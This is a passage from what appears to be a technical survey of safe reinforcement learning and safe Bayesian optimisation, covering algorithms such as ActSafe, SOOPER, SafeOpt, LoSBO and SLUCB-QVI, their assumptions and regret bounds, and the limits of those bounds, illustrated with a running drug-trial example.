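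To certify a region, the learner uses a Lyapunov function v, which is like the height of a landscape whose lowest point is at the target. If the policy moves the system downhill from every state with v(s) ≤ c, the system can never leave that region. The learner does not know f exactly, so it requires the upper confidence bound on v at the next state to be lower than v at the current state. It checks this on a grid of states, with a safety margin for the states in between.

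The learner then chooses the most uncertain state-action pair from which the system is certain to land inside the region. The new data shrink the intervals, which allows a better policy and a larger region. Berkenkamp and colleagues compare this learner with an oracle that knows the next height to within ε wherever it has certified safety. With probability at least 1−δ, the learner never leaves the true region of attraction and, after finitely many observations, certifies everything the oracle could.

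In simulation, the learner started from a model of the pendulum with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 observations its neural network policy had a much larger certified region, and the pendulum had never fallen. The test departs from the theory because Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2, which makes the guarantee hold for each state separately instead of jointly, and used a practical policy update that gives up the guarantee about exploration. The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per state variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 points, and a system with six state variables needs a trillion.

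### ActSafe: expand first, earn later

In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) return to the cost budget and apply expansion to whole policies. Their learner starts with a set of policies known to be safe. It adds a new policy π if some certified policy π′ satisfies

pessimistic cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ b,

where D limits how much the expected cost can change between the two policies. This is the dose calculation again, with D in place of 0.01 per milligram.

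D grows quickly with the length of the episode, because a slightly different action can change all later states. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a change in the action moves the next state by the same amount. Keeping D below 1 then requires the two policies' actions to differ by at most about 0.00001. The practical version of ActSafe drops D and accepts any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. The argument used for the earlier algorithms shows that this is safe.

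In the first stage, ActSafe ignores the task's reward and runs the certified policy whose path has the highest model uncertainty, so its data shrink the confidence set as fast as possible. In the second stage, it maximises reward within the certified set. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes the same division in StageOpt, a 2018 successor to SafeOpt. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) make expansion the whole task. They start from one known safe control, sample wherever the model is most uncertain, and stop once the uncertainty is low everywhere in the certified set. The method produces a model of the system and uses no reward.

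As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode is safe and the policy returned after the first stage is within ε of the best policy in the reachable set. The required length n of this stage satisfies

n/(Γβ⁴) ≥ constant × (m + 1)H⁶/ε²,

where m is the number of expansion steps that define the reachable set. Doubling the episode length H multiplies the right-hand side by 64. Since β grows like √Γ, the left-hand side can become large enough only if Γ³ grows more slowly than n.

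This guarantee covers only simple regret. The learner may collect no reward during the first stage, and the theorem doesn't bound that loss. A designer who knows the number of episodes K could still derive a cumulative bound. If the first stage takes about 1/ε² episodes and every later episode loses at most ε, the total loss is about 1/ε² + Kε. Choosing ε to minimize this total gives a bound of order K^(2/3), if Γ grows only logarithmically, compared with the usual √K. Regret would also be measured against the best policy in the reachable set for that ε, which may not contain the best safe policy.

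In experiments with Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored a pendulum and a cart-pole (a pole hinged to a moving cart) for ten episodes each without incurring any safety cost. A version that used only the average prediction was unsafe. ActSafe's pessimism led to a lower final reward. A neural network version that learns from camera images needed 200,000 steps of initial data, less than 5% of the total, during which nothing enforced safety. It then violated the limits much less than the other methods. On three tasks where the robot receives a reward only at the goal, this version far outperformed one that pursued reward from the start, which supports the case for expanding the safe set.

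### SOOPER: a tally of cost and a policy to fall back on

Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) to earn reward while it expands the set of policies known to be safe. The algorithm starts from a cautious baseline policy, called the prior. Designers can train the prior in a simulator with randomly varied physical parameters, adding a cost wherever the variants' predictions differ. They can also train it on recorded data, with a penalty for entering states that the data do not cover.

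Like CPO, SOOPER plans for episodes without a fixed end and uses a discount factor γ. During an episode it keeps a tally of the discounted cost so far. Before each step, its current policy π_k proposes an action, and SOOPER carries it out only if

tally + γ^t · Q(s_t, a_t) < b.

Q is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking this action and then following the prior. If the tally plus this forecast is within the budget, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, the prior takes over for the rest of the episode. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 5 and the tally is 2. The car carries out the action if the forecast is 2.4, since the total is 4.4, but the prior takes over if the forecast is 3.5, since the total is 5.5.

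Computing Q for the worst model in the confidence set would be too hard, so SOOPER uses the average model and adds λσ_n to the cost of every step. The proof requires λ to be proportional to

(γ/(1−γ)) · (1 + √q) · β/σ.

With γ = 0.99 and four state variables, the first two factors multiply to 297, so a small uncertainty about the dynamics can make the forecast very high.

SOOPER trains π_k in its learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends when the prior would take over in the real environment. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would still collect. If the prior would collect a further reward of 3 from some state and a safe route would collect 8, the learner gains 5 by finding that route. This planning problem has no cost constraint, so standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

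At every simulated step, the learner also receives a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty σ_n. As in OPLB-SP, one part of the bonus covers errors in the predicted reward and the other covers the reward lost to pessimism. Here the second part leads the learner to collect data that will delay future switches to the prior, so a single objective covers reward, exploration and expansion of the set of policies known to be safe.

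### What the two theorems assume

Both theorems rest on four numbered assumptions:

1. The noise is Gaussian with mean zero and a fixed variance, and it is independent from step to step.
2. The dynamics, reward and cost change at limited rates, and the learner knows the limits.
3. Each component of f has a kernel norm of at most B, which the learner knows, and the kernel is bounded.
4. The prior draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution with positive variance, cut off at the edges of the allowed range. It meets the budget in every model in the initial confidence set. In the true environment, with probability at least 1−δ, its expected cost from every state is at most that of the best safe policy.

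The model's confidence intervals must also be correct in every episode. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and known, although Wendl and colleagues show how to extend it to unknown ones that satisfy a condition like the third. The regret analysis also requires the best safe policy to stay strictly below the budget and to spread its choices enough that the probability density of its actions never exceeds some limit.

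The last part of the fourth assumption requires more than a safe prior. A prior could meet the budget on average and still handle one kind of corner worse than the best safe policy. In that case, according to Wendl and colleagues, SOOPER converges to the best policy from which the prior can safely take over at any moment.

Under these assumptions, the first theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, the policy used in every episode has an expected discounted cost of at most b. The second bounds the cumulative regret over K episodes by a term of order Γ^(7/2)·√K, where Γ is the information gain from about K log K observations.

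### Where luck breaks the safety proof

The first theorem can fail even when its assumptions are met, because the budget limits expected cost but the tally counts realised cost. Suppose the budget b is 0.35 and the car passes ten shortcuts, each with a 30% chance of a collision that costs 1. The prior never collides, and the learner's model is exact. Before the first shortcut the tally is 0 and the forecast is 0.3, so SOOPER allows it. If the car gets through, the tally is still 0 and SOOPER allows the next one. The chance of a collision in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The expected cost is therefore about 0.97, nearly three times the budget, and discounting with γ = 0.99 barely changes this.

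Gaussian noise can produce such a case if each shortcut brings the car close enough to an obstacle. The proof bounds the expected cost when the prior takes over at a given step by averaging over all possible outcomes of the previous step, including the lucky ones, after which SOOPER would have continued and taken another risk.

A tally of expected costs would avoid the problem. The first shortcut would use up 0.3 of the budget whether or not the car collided, and the second would bring the total to 0.6, so SOOPER would reject it. This works because a policy's expected cost equals the prior's expected cost plus the extra cost each action is expected to add.

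Unlucky episodes cause a problem for the regret proof. Suppose the best safe policy takes exactly one shortcut per episode, at an expected cost of 0.3. After a collision, it drives on and keeps earning reward, but SOOPER's tally is then 1, so SOOPER must use the prior for the rest of the episode, however good its model is. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the tally plus forecast stays below the budget by a positive gap δ_c, at every step and after every possible history of the best safe policy. Wendl and colleagues derive the gap from the fact that the best safe policy is strictly within the budget, but that fact concerns only its average cost. Neither problem arises if a policy's realised cost hardly varies from one episode to the next.

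### How the regret bound arises

With a positive δ_c, the regret splits into two sums over the K episodes:

Reg(K) ≤ Σ [V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π⋆ with switching)] + Σ [best planning value − planning value of π_k].

The first sum compares the best safe policy with the same policy under SOOPER's switching rule. The two differ only when pessimism triggers a switch to the prior. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a switch is at most proportional to the model's uncertainty divided by δ_c, so it falls as the model improves.

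This uncertainty concerns actions that SOOPER refused and collected no data on. The proof bounds this uncertainty using the randomness of the prior. Because the prior occasionally takes every possible action, the average uncertainty after a refused action is at most a constant C times the average uncertainty after the prior's own actions. The best safe policy must also spread its choices across actions, or it could concentrate on one that the prior almost never takes.

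The second sum concerns the planning problem, which has no cost constraint, so the usual argument for optimistic algorithms applies. The real policy earns at least its planning value, because the final reward in the planning problem underestimates what the prior will earn.

Both sums are at most a factor times the total uncertainty along the paths SOOPER actually followed, and that total grows like √(ΓK). The largest part of the factor is the square of the expansion bonus. The bonus grows like β³ and β grows like √Γ, so the factor grows like Γ³ and the product grows like Γ^(7/2)·√K.

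### When the bound is sublinear

The bound grows more slowly than K only if Γ⁷ does. Whether it does depends on the kernel and on the input dimension D, the number of state variables plus action variables.

For the squared exponential kernel, which assumes an extremely smooth function, Γ grows no faster than (log K)^(D+1), so the bound is sublinear in every dimension. But the bound can take a very long time to become useful. For a cart-pole, which has four state variables and one action variable (D = 5), the bound falls below K only after about 10⁹⁹ episodes, ignoring constants.

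Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, with smoothness set by a parameter ν. Their information gain grows like K^(D/(2ν+D)), apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound is sublinear only if 7D < 2ν + D, or ν > 3D. The cart-pole would need ν above 15. Common choices are 1.5 and 2.5, which are too small even for a single input. At ν = 2.5, the cart-pole's bound grows like K^2.25, faster than the regret of a learner that never improves. The theorems for ActSafe and for the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues have a weaker condition, that Γ³ grow more slowly than the number of episodes, which requires ν > D.

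The constants are also large. The bound contains C²/δ_c², and C grows exponentially as the prior becomes less random. For two action variables between −1 and 1, such as steering and throttle, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes C at least 3.5 million. A very predictable prior may be desirable in a car, but it makes the bound much worse.

### Tests in simulation

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks: a cart-pole, a walking robot, a humanoid, a point robot that avoids hazards and a race car. They trained each prior under the wrong dynamics, for example with a different pole length or motor strength, and then continued learning under the true ones. The race car's training simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground. They used five random seeds for every experiment and estimated each policy's expected reward and cost from 128 trajectories.

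They compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same priors:

- SAILR also hands control to a backup policy and trains on episodes that end there. It intervenes when an action looks too costly compared with the backup's own choice, and the designer has to set the penalty for ending an episode. Its guarantee covers only simple regret and relies on interventions becoming rare, without conditions that ensure they do.
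- CRPO improves reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost when it is not. It has no safety guarantee during learning.
- The primal-dual method also has no such guarantee.

SOOPER was the only method whose highest recorded average cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks. On each task, its final reward was at least as high as that of any other method that stayed within the budget. An average over 128 trajectories has a standard error of about 9% of the standard deviation between them, so large violations would have been visible. The shortcut problem evidently had little effect here, probably because costs in these tasks build up over many steps and depend less on any one chance event.

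Wendl and colleagues trained a prior on 2 million recorded transitions from a navigation task. SOOPER then improved on it safely and outperformed all three alternatives. In another test, SOOPER controlled the cart-pole from three successive greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels, using an image encoder pretrained in simulations with different dynamics. It stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible reward.

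In further experiments, the researchers halved the size of the goal in a navigation task. A learner that began with the prior's skills succeeded, but two that started from scratch had not succeeded after 200 episodes, even though one of them could fall back on the same prior. When simulated episodes no longer ended early, the learner kept triggering the prior because nothing in training discouraged it. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1, although this noise was not Gaussian.

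### The race car and the limits of the theorems

In the hardware test, a small remote-controlled car that received 60 commands per second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Collisions counted against the safety budget, more heavily at higher speed, and so did leaving the arena. In results averaged over five runs, SOOPER started from a prior trained in a simulator, roughly doubled the reward during training and stayed within the budget throughout. It also improved safely on a prior trained from 25,000 recorded transitions. Five runs are even weaker evidence of a small failure probability than the 20 runs used to test DOPE.

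The theorems do not cover the system that drove the car. They require correct confidence intervals, but the practical version measures uncertainty by the disagreement among a group of neural networks, and this estimate may be too low. Standard training methods only approximate the cost forecast and the policy, so the forecast may fall below the true cost. The networks also learn the reward and cost functions, and nobody has shown that these functions satisfy the conditions of the extended proof. Because of delays in the car's motors and the motion-capture system, the next state depends on more than the current state and action. The experiments also measure undiscounted costs, whereas the theorems bound discounted costs.

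The size of the uncertainty bonus is another difference. Its formula contains δ_c, which the learner does not know, so in practice the designer has to tune the bonus. In the cart-pole task, too small a bonus left the certified region too narrow, and too large a bonus wasted episodes on exploration. Vignola and colleagues, who include several of SOOPER's designers, criticise this tuning and say the cost forecast is too cautious.

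Their alternative draws complete dynamics models at random from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened budget in each one. Instead of using a bonus, they require each episode to yield a minimum amount of information, so the learner can pursue reward alone whenever the policy that does so is informative enough. Their safety theorem requires at least one sampled model to be close to the true dynamics, which can take a great many samples. With four state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives at least 8,900 models, before any requirement on how close the match must be. They report that far fewer are enough in practice. They prove a bound on simple regret instead of cumulative regret.

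## When the uncertainty estimate is wrong or the environment changes

The safety and regret proofs both rely on the confidence event, in which the true environment stays in the confidence set throughout. The error probability δ does not cover failures of this event that occur because the designer made the confidence set too small or because the environment changed after the learner collected its data.

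### What a calibrated model requires

Wendl and colleagues call a model of the dynamics well calibrated if, with probability at least 1−δ, all its intervals of β standard deviations either side of the prediction contain the true values. This is easy to arrange in the drug trial, because costs are 0 or 1 and Hoeffding's inequality otherwise requires only independent patients. For continuous dynamics, the designer has to know the constants in SOOPER's assumptions: the noise level, the norm limit B and the limits on rates of change.

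If one of these constants is too low, the intervals are too narrow. Suppose the learner in the trial uses intervals half as wide as they should be. After 100 patients on F, it adds 0.07 to the observed average instead of 0.14. If only 50 of the 100 had a reaction, its upper bound on F's cost is 0.57, below the true cost of 0.6. It then gives F to 53% of patients, at a true cost of 0.37, whereas the correct interval would have kept the share at 47% and the cost at 0.33. A sample of 100 patients leads to an unsafe policy about 9% of the time with the narrower intervals, compared with about 0.3% with the correct ones.

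The guarantee weakens even more. The interval's width depends so weakly on the failure probability δ that a modest error in the width corresponds to a huge error in δ. For example, if an interval is half as wide as Hoeffding's inequality requires for a failure probability of one in a million, the inequality only guarantees a failure probability of at most about 5%.

### Guessed widths in safe Bayesian optimisation

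Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined how people use SafeOpt, an algorithm that expands a set of inputs known to be safe. Every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a guess, typically 2, 3 or 4, because the usual formulas often give intervals too wide to allow any exploration.

In 10,000 runs on a random test function, SafeOpt with β = 2 tried an unsafe input in 2,862. A sharper formula for β uses the inputs actually tested instead of the maximum information gain. With the function's true norm of 10 in this formula, no run was unsafe. When the norm was set to 2.5 instead, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although δ = 0.01 allows only about 100.

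These figures come from the worst of 100 test functions. The averages are much lower:

| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |

With the norm bound of 2.5, the average is below the permitted 1%. But the theorem's 1% limit applies separately to each function that meets its assumptions, and a user has only one function, which may be the worst one.

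A designer can't simply choose a very large bound, because two thirds of the runs never got started when the bound was twice the true norm (last column). Fiedler and colleagues also argue that nobody currently knows how to derive a norm bound from the kind of knowledge engineers have. The general formulas they review for the norm can give lower bounds from function values, but safety requires an upper bound. The designer can't tune β by trial and error either, since the trials would also have to be safe.

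A wrong kernel causes similar trouble. When the researchers assumed that the function varied over distances four times longer than it really did, they found unsafe inputs in 12.57% of all runs. (They give 9.43% for the worst function, which cannot be lower than the average, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

### Safety from smoothness alone

Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm, LoSBO, still uses a Gaussian process to decide what to test, but not what is safe. Its safety check requires only a limit on how fast the function can change and a limit E on the measurement error. In the earlier dose example, each extra milligram adds at most 0.01 to the risk, and the budget is 0.35. If a test at 10 mg measures a risk of 0.08 and E is 0.05, the true risk there is at most 0.13. That leaves 0.22, which is enough for another 22 mg, so every dose up to 32 mg is safe.

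If the two limits are correct, LoSBO is safe with certainty, whatever β the designer chooses. In the experiments it was never unsafe, and it reached 91% of the best possible score (measured from the safety threshold), compared with 82% for SafeOpt with the correct norm. However, the researchers computed the limit on the rate of change from the test functions and added 10%, whereas a real user would have to know the limit in advance. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores enough, and the researchers suspect that it can get stuck in unusual cases.

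The limit on measurement error is a serious restriction in the drug trial. Each patient either has a reaction or does not, so a single result can differ from the true risk by almost 1, and with a limit that large the rule would certify nothing. Averaging over many patients would reduce the error, but the limit would then hold only with high probability.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) assumes nothing about the shape of the constraint function. In exchange, it allows some unsafe attempts. The designer sets the rate at which they may occur, which must be greater than zero.

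### Neural-network ensembles

For larger systems, Vignola and colleagues use an ensemble of neural networks, as SOOPER does. They say this version is a heuristic that their theorems do not cover, and that networks trained from scratch are usually poorly calibrated at first. They therefore begin by training the networks on recorded data, including 25,000 transitions for the race car.

Wendl and colleagues mention recalibration as a remedy. The designer checks how often the model's intervals contain the true value on data the model has not seen, and widens them if they miss too often. This corrects the intervals on average for the kind of data available, but the safety proof requires correct intervals for actions the learner has not yet tried, for which no data exist.

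The evidence for ensembles comes mostly from training runs that stayed within the cost budget. Vignola and colleagues trained 25 learners, each with five networks, on each simulated task and report that all of them stayed within the budget throughout. On the race car, they compared the full ensemble with a version that used only its average cost forecast. The full ensemble stayed within the budget in three runs of 75 episodes, while the average-only version had higher costs during training. So disagreement between the networks helps indicate their errors. But even 25 independent runs without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, and these runs were not fully independent, because they shared five pretrained models per task.

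### Enforcing the budget in sampled models

The theory of Vignola and colleagues enforces a tightened budget in M sampled models, and one of these must be within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The learner can draw the models before it has any data, so this argument does not need the later confidence intervals to be correct. It still needs the norm bound, because the required number of models is

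M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−q(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where q is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) grows as the match has to be closer.

This number grows very quickly with B. In the earlier example with four state variables, doubling B from 2 to 4 raises the minimum from 8,900 to about 240 trillion, even with φ(ζ) set to zero. The match must also be very close, because the budget must shrink by ζ√q·H²/σ when each step costs at most 1. With 100 steps, four state variables and a noise level σ of 0.1, ζ must be below 0.000005 to keep this reduction below 1.

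Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their Gaussian-process experiments, to match the amount of computation ActSafe uses. For the cart-pole, the formula would allow only 30 models if B were at most about 1.1, again ignoring φ(ζ). The theory also assumes that each sampled model stays fixed, whereas the main experiments drew a new random error at every simulated step. The learner never violated the limit on either task, while one that used only the average prediction violated it on both. Sampling evidently helps, but the theorem does not explain why 30 models are enough.

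### Shielding with a backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) makes safety depend less on the learned model. The method starts with a simple backup controller and a region of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. Before each step, a Gaussian process predicts what would happen if the system took the learner's proposed action once and then followed the backup for N steps. If the predicted probability of staying safe and returning to the region is at least 1 − ε_t, the system takes the learner's action; otherwise, it takes the backup's.

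If the system starts in the region and the tolerances ε_t add up to ε, it stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε. For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.05, an equal split gives each step a tolerance of 0.00005. The proof puts no conditions on the learner's policy, so it can be any neural network.

Inside the region, the backup is safe even if the Gaussian process is wrong. But the Gaussian process's predictions determine when the system may leave, and an overconfident prediction can let the system reach a state from which the backup cannot bring it back. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee therefore assumes a properly calibrated model. They fit the kernel's length scales to the data, so unrepresentative early data could make the model overconfident. They also assume the region is given, and finding one requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

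### Intervals that go out of date

A correct interval becomes wrong if the environment changes. Suppose 500 patients in a 10,000-patient trial have received F, and 60% of them had a reaction. The learner's upper bound on F's reaction rate is 71%, and it gives F to 41% of patients. A new batch of the drug then raises F's true reaction rate to 90%, so the same policy now has an overall reaction rate of 43%. Because the learner averages old and new patients, its upper bound would reach 90% only after about 3,000 more patients had received F. The trial ends before then, so every policy the learner uses after the change is unsafe.

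A learner told of the new batch could discard its old data. But Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that no learner can guarantee both low regret and low violation when costs may change at any time without warning. Their proof uses a small game in which the learner chooses a bold or cautious action each round, while an opponent makes the round mild or harsh. The learner's average cost must not exceed 0 in the long run.

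| | Mild round | Harsh round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight whose average cost over all rounds is at most 0. If at most half the rounds are harsh, this policy always plays bold and earns 1 per round.

The opponent keeps the rounds harsh until bold makes up at most three quarters of the learner's actions so far. It then plays the same number of mild rounds and starts again. Suppose the first harsh phase lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner plays bold in 750 of them. It earns 750 − 250 = 500 in that phase and at most 1,000 in the mild rounds. Half of the rounds were harsh, so always playing bold would have met the constraint and earned 2,000. The learner earns at least 500 less than that because it had to become cautious before it could know that mild rounds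 would follow.

If the learner never becomes cautious, the harsh rounds never end, and its average cost approaches 0.5 or more. Mannor and colleagues show that a learner that meets the constraint falls short of the benchmark by at least 1/8 per round at the end of every cycle, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This holds even if the learner knows the whole table and sees every past choice of the opponent. The result also covers weak totals, in which mild rounds offset harsh ones, so zero violation with sublinear regret is impossible too.

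### Easier benchmarks

Mannor and colleagues also found the highest target a learner can reach under one constraint. In the game, this target is 0.5 per round instead of 1 when half the rounds are harsh.

Later researchers have mostly restricted the policies in the benchmark. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, require the benchmark to meet the budget over every window of K rounds, not just over the whole run. A policy that always plays bold then breaks this requirement whenever a harsh phase fills a window, so the opponent's strategy no longer works. The strictest version requires the benchmark to be safe in every round. In the game, such a policy plays bold half the time and earns only 0.25 per round. The √K bounds of Yu, Wei and Lee for arbitrarily changing costs must also rely on a weaker benchmark than the one in the impossibility result.

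Other algorithms aim for a fraction of the best reward. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, explain where the fraction comes from. Suppose costs exceed the budget by at most 1, and some policy stays below the budget by ρ in every round. Playing the best policy in hindsight with probability ρ/(1+ρ), and that safe policy otherwise, keeps the expected cost within the budget in every round. A learner can therefore compete with that fraction of the best reward.

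Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, prove such a result for problems with many steps. Their algorithm's weak violation grows like √K even if no strictly safe policy exists. If one does exist, the algorithm's total reward falls short of ρ/(1+ρ) times the best reward possible without a budget by an amount that also grows only like √K, where ρ is the strictly safe policy's margin at the worst state and action it uses. In the drug trial, ρ = 0.25, so the fraction is one fifth. One fifth of F's reward of 0.9 is 0.18, less than the 0.2 a learner would earn by always playing B.

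The algorithm starts by estimating costs with plain averages. When the total violation exceeds a threshold that allows for chance, the algorithm gives more weight to recent observations, which is what the learner needed after the new batch of F. But by the end of a 10,000-patient trial, the threshold in the theorem is over 20,000, more than the total violation could ever be, so the learner would use plain averages throughout.

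### Bounds that depend on the amount of change

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues keep the full benchmark and let the bounds grow with the amount of change, C. C is the sum, over all rounds, of the distance between the expected costs and the best-fitting fixed costs. Their results cover problems with one decision per round and assume that some policy is strictly safe in every round. The learner does not need to know C, and the rewards may change arbitrarily.

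If the learner sees the costs of all actions after each round, its regret and strong violation are both of order √K + C. If it sees only the result of the action it took, as a doctor sees only the result of the drug given, the violation bound stays the same but the regret bound rises to √K + C√K.

Suppose a fault raises F's cost by 0.3 for 50 of 10,000 patients. Then C is 15, and ignoring constants, the bounds are 115 for violation and 1,600 for regret. If the increase instead starts halfway through the trial and is permanent, C is 1,500 and the regret bound is about 150,000, far above the maximum possible regret of 10,000. These bounds are therefore useful for brief disturbances but not for a permanent change of this size.

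They also do not keep every episode safe. When the learner observes only the costs of its own actions, the algorithm first tries all actions equally often for about √K rounds, whether or not this is safe. If F's cost can change without warning, the only policies certain to be safe in every episode are those that would be safe at any cost F might have. As long as B's cost stays at 0.1, these are the policies that give F to at most 27.8% of patients, the share the mixing rule allowed before the first patient.

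## Limits on single steps, and states with no way back

A budget for the expected total cost of an episode suits harms that add up, but it does not control when they occur. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which may draw a lot of power for a moment but must not empty its battery. Suppose the battery holds 100 units and a flight has 10 steps. Climbing over a wall takes 30 units in one step, and each of the other nine steps takes 5, so the flight uses 75. A limit of 10 units on every step would also protect the battery, but it would forbid the climb.

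Collisions are different, because no number of careful steps makes up for one in which the drone hits somebody. A per-step limit ℓ requires

c(s_h, a_h) ≤ ℓ at every step h of every episode,

where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s. Any policy that meets this limit also keeps its total cost within Hℓ. The reverse is not true, since a policy with a total of Hℓ can concentrate the cost in a single step.

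### Mean costs and actual outcomes

A per-step limit often still applies to an average cost. In the drug trial, a limit of 0.35 on the mean cost of whichever drug the learner gives rules out F for every patient and leaves only B. If the limit applies only to the cost averaged over the learner's random choice of drug, the half-and-half policy is safe again.

A limit on what actually happens would rule out even B. Such a limit is realistic only if the randomness is small and bounded. For example, a robot may have to stay inside a corridor in any wind, and its designer may know how strong the gusts can be.

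### A known safe action and an estimated safe set

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies problems with one decision per round. An action's expected loss and its safety cost depend linearly on the same unknown weights. The learner never observes the safety cost and has to infer it from the losses. It starts out knowing that the zero action has zero safety cost and that the weights are no larger than a given limit. These two facts define a region of safe actions, like the doses of up to 35 mg in the earlier example.

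The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first plays random actions from this region for a number of rounds. It then computes an estimated safe set, which contains every action that meets the limit for all weights in the confidence set. From then on it plays the action in this set with the lowest optimistic loss.

How much regret safety adds depends on how close the best safe action is to the safety limit. In the dose example used for SafeOpt, the true risk was 0.006 per milligram and doses up to 58.3 mg were safe. Suppose the benefit always rises with the dose. If the largest dose on sale is 40 mg, that dose is the best choice, and its risk of 0.24 is 0.11 below the limit of 0.35. The estimated safe set will include it once the learner overestimates its risk by less than 0.11. If doses above 58.3 mg are also on sale, the best safe dose is 58.3 mg, which is right at the limit, so any overestimate of its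 risk excludes it.

If the best action is inside the boundary by a known gap, the number of random rounds Safe-LUCB needs grows only logarithmically with the run length T, and its regret is Õ(√T). If the action is on the boundary, or the gap is unknown, the bound is Õ(T^(2/3)). As with ActSafe, the exponent is 2/3 because a longer opening phase adds regret but reduces the error in every later round. Over a million rounds, the regret bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

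Amani and colleagues left open whether the slower rate was necessary. It is not necessary in the closely related setting where the learner also observes costs, because the larger reward bonus of OPLB-SP gives a √T rate wherever the best action lies. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) obtained √T regret up to a logarithmic factor by combining known safe actions with exploratory ones. Its problem is easier in one respect, because the limit is a minimum on the expected reward itself, so the best action is also the one furthest from the limit.

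### SLUCB-QVI: a safe action in every state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) extended the approach to problems with many steps. Its algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, makes the same linearity assumption as OPSE-LCMDP, with D known features. It also assumes that the learner knows one safe action in every state and that action's mean cost. At each step, the learner discards every action whose pessimistic cost is above the limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest optimistic reward over the rest of the episode.

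The exploration bonus again has to make up for pessimism about cost, so SLUCB-QVI multiplies it by up to κ = 1 + 2H/m, where m is the smallest gap between the limit and the cost of a known safe action. With H = 10 steps and m = 0.25, κ is 81. The stated regret bound is of order κ√(D³H⁴K), ignoring logarithmic factors.

SLUCB-QVI picks a single action in each state, so it cannot reduce risk by randomizing between a risky action and a safer one. It needs intermediate actions instead. Suppose a clinic has only indivisible 50 mg tablets. Their true risk is 0.30, which is safe, but the learner cannot rule out an unsafe risk of 0.50, so it can never try a tablet. If the tablets were divisible, it could start at 35 mg and work upwards.

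The theorem therefore assumes that the action set is star-convex, meaning that every point on a straight line from the features of any action to those of the known safe action must belong to an available action. This rules out ordinary problems with a short list of separate actions, such as a choice between two drugs. A randomised version of the algorithm drops the assumption and could give the undivided tablet with a probability of 70%, for an average risk of at most 0.35, but the limit then no longer applies to the action the learner actually takes.

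### When the set of allowed actions jumps

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports an error in the regret proof of SLUCB-QVI. The algorithm's safety proof does not depend on the faulty step.

The regret proof needs confidence intervals that are correct for every value function (an estimate of future reward from each state) the algorithm might produce. There are infinitely many such functions, so the usual argument applies a union bound to a finite collection that comes close to all of them. This works without safety limits because a small change in the learner's estimates changes the values only slightly. With safety limits, the estimates also determine which actions the learner may take.

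Roknilamouki and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with actions numbered from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, each with a value equal to its number. If the estimated cost rises just enough to exclude the action 2/3, the best remaining action is 1/3, so the value halves. This jump can occur at a different cost estimate in each state. The finite collection then needs at least as many functions as there are states, which makes the union bound useless for very large problems.

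In a star-convex set, the learner can respond to a slightly higher cost estimate by moving slightly towards the known safe action, so the value changes smoothly. Roknilamouki and colleagues use this to repair the proof. The corrected bound is larger only by a factor that grows like √log(1/ℓ).

They also designed an algorithm, NCS-LSVI, for action sets with gaps. In their example, a car at a junction can either slow down to let another car pass or accelerate to merge ahead of it, but any speed in between would cause a collision. The theorem allows such gaps except in a small region around the known safe action and on the part of each line towards that action where the cost is just below the limit. This assumption is not always weaker than star-convexity, which does not require a region without gaps around the safe action.

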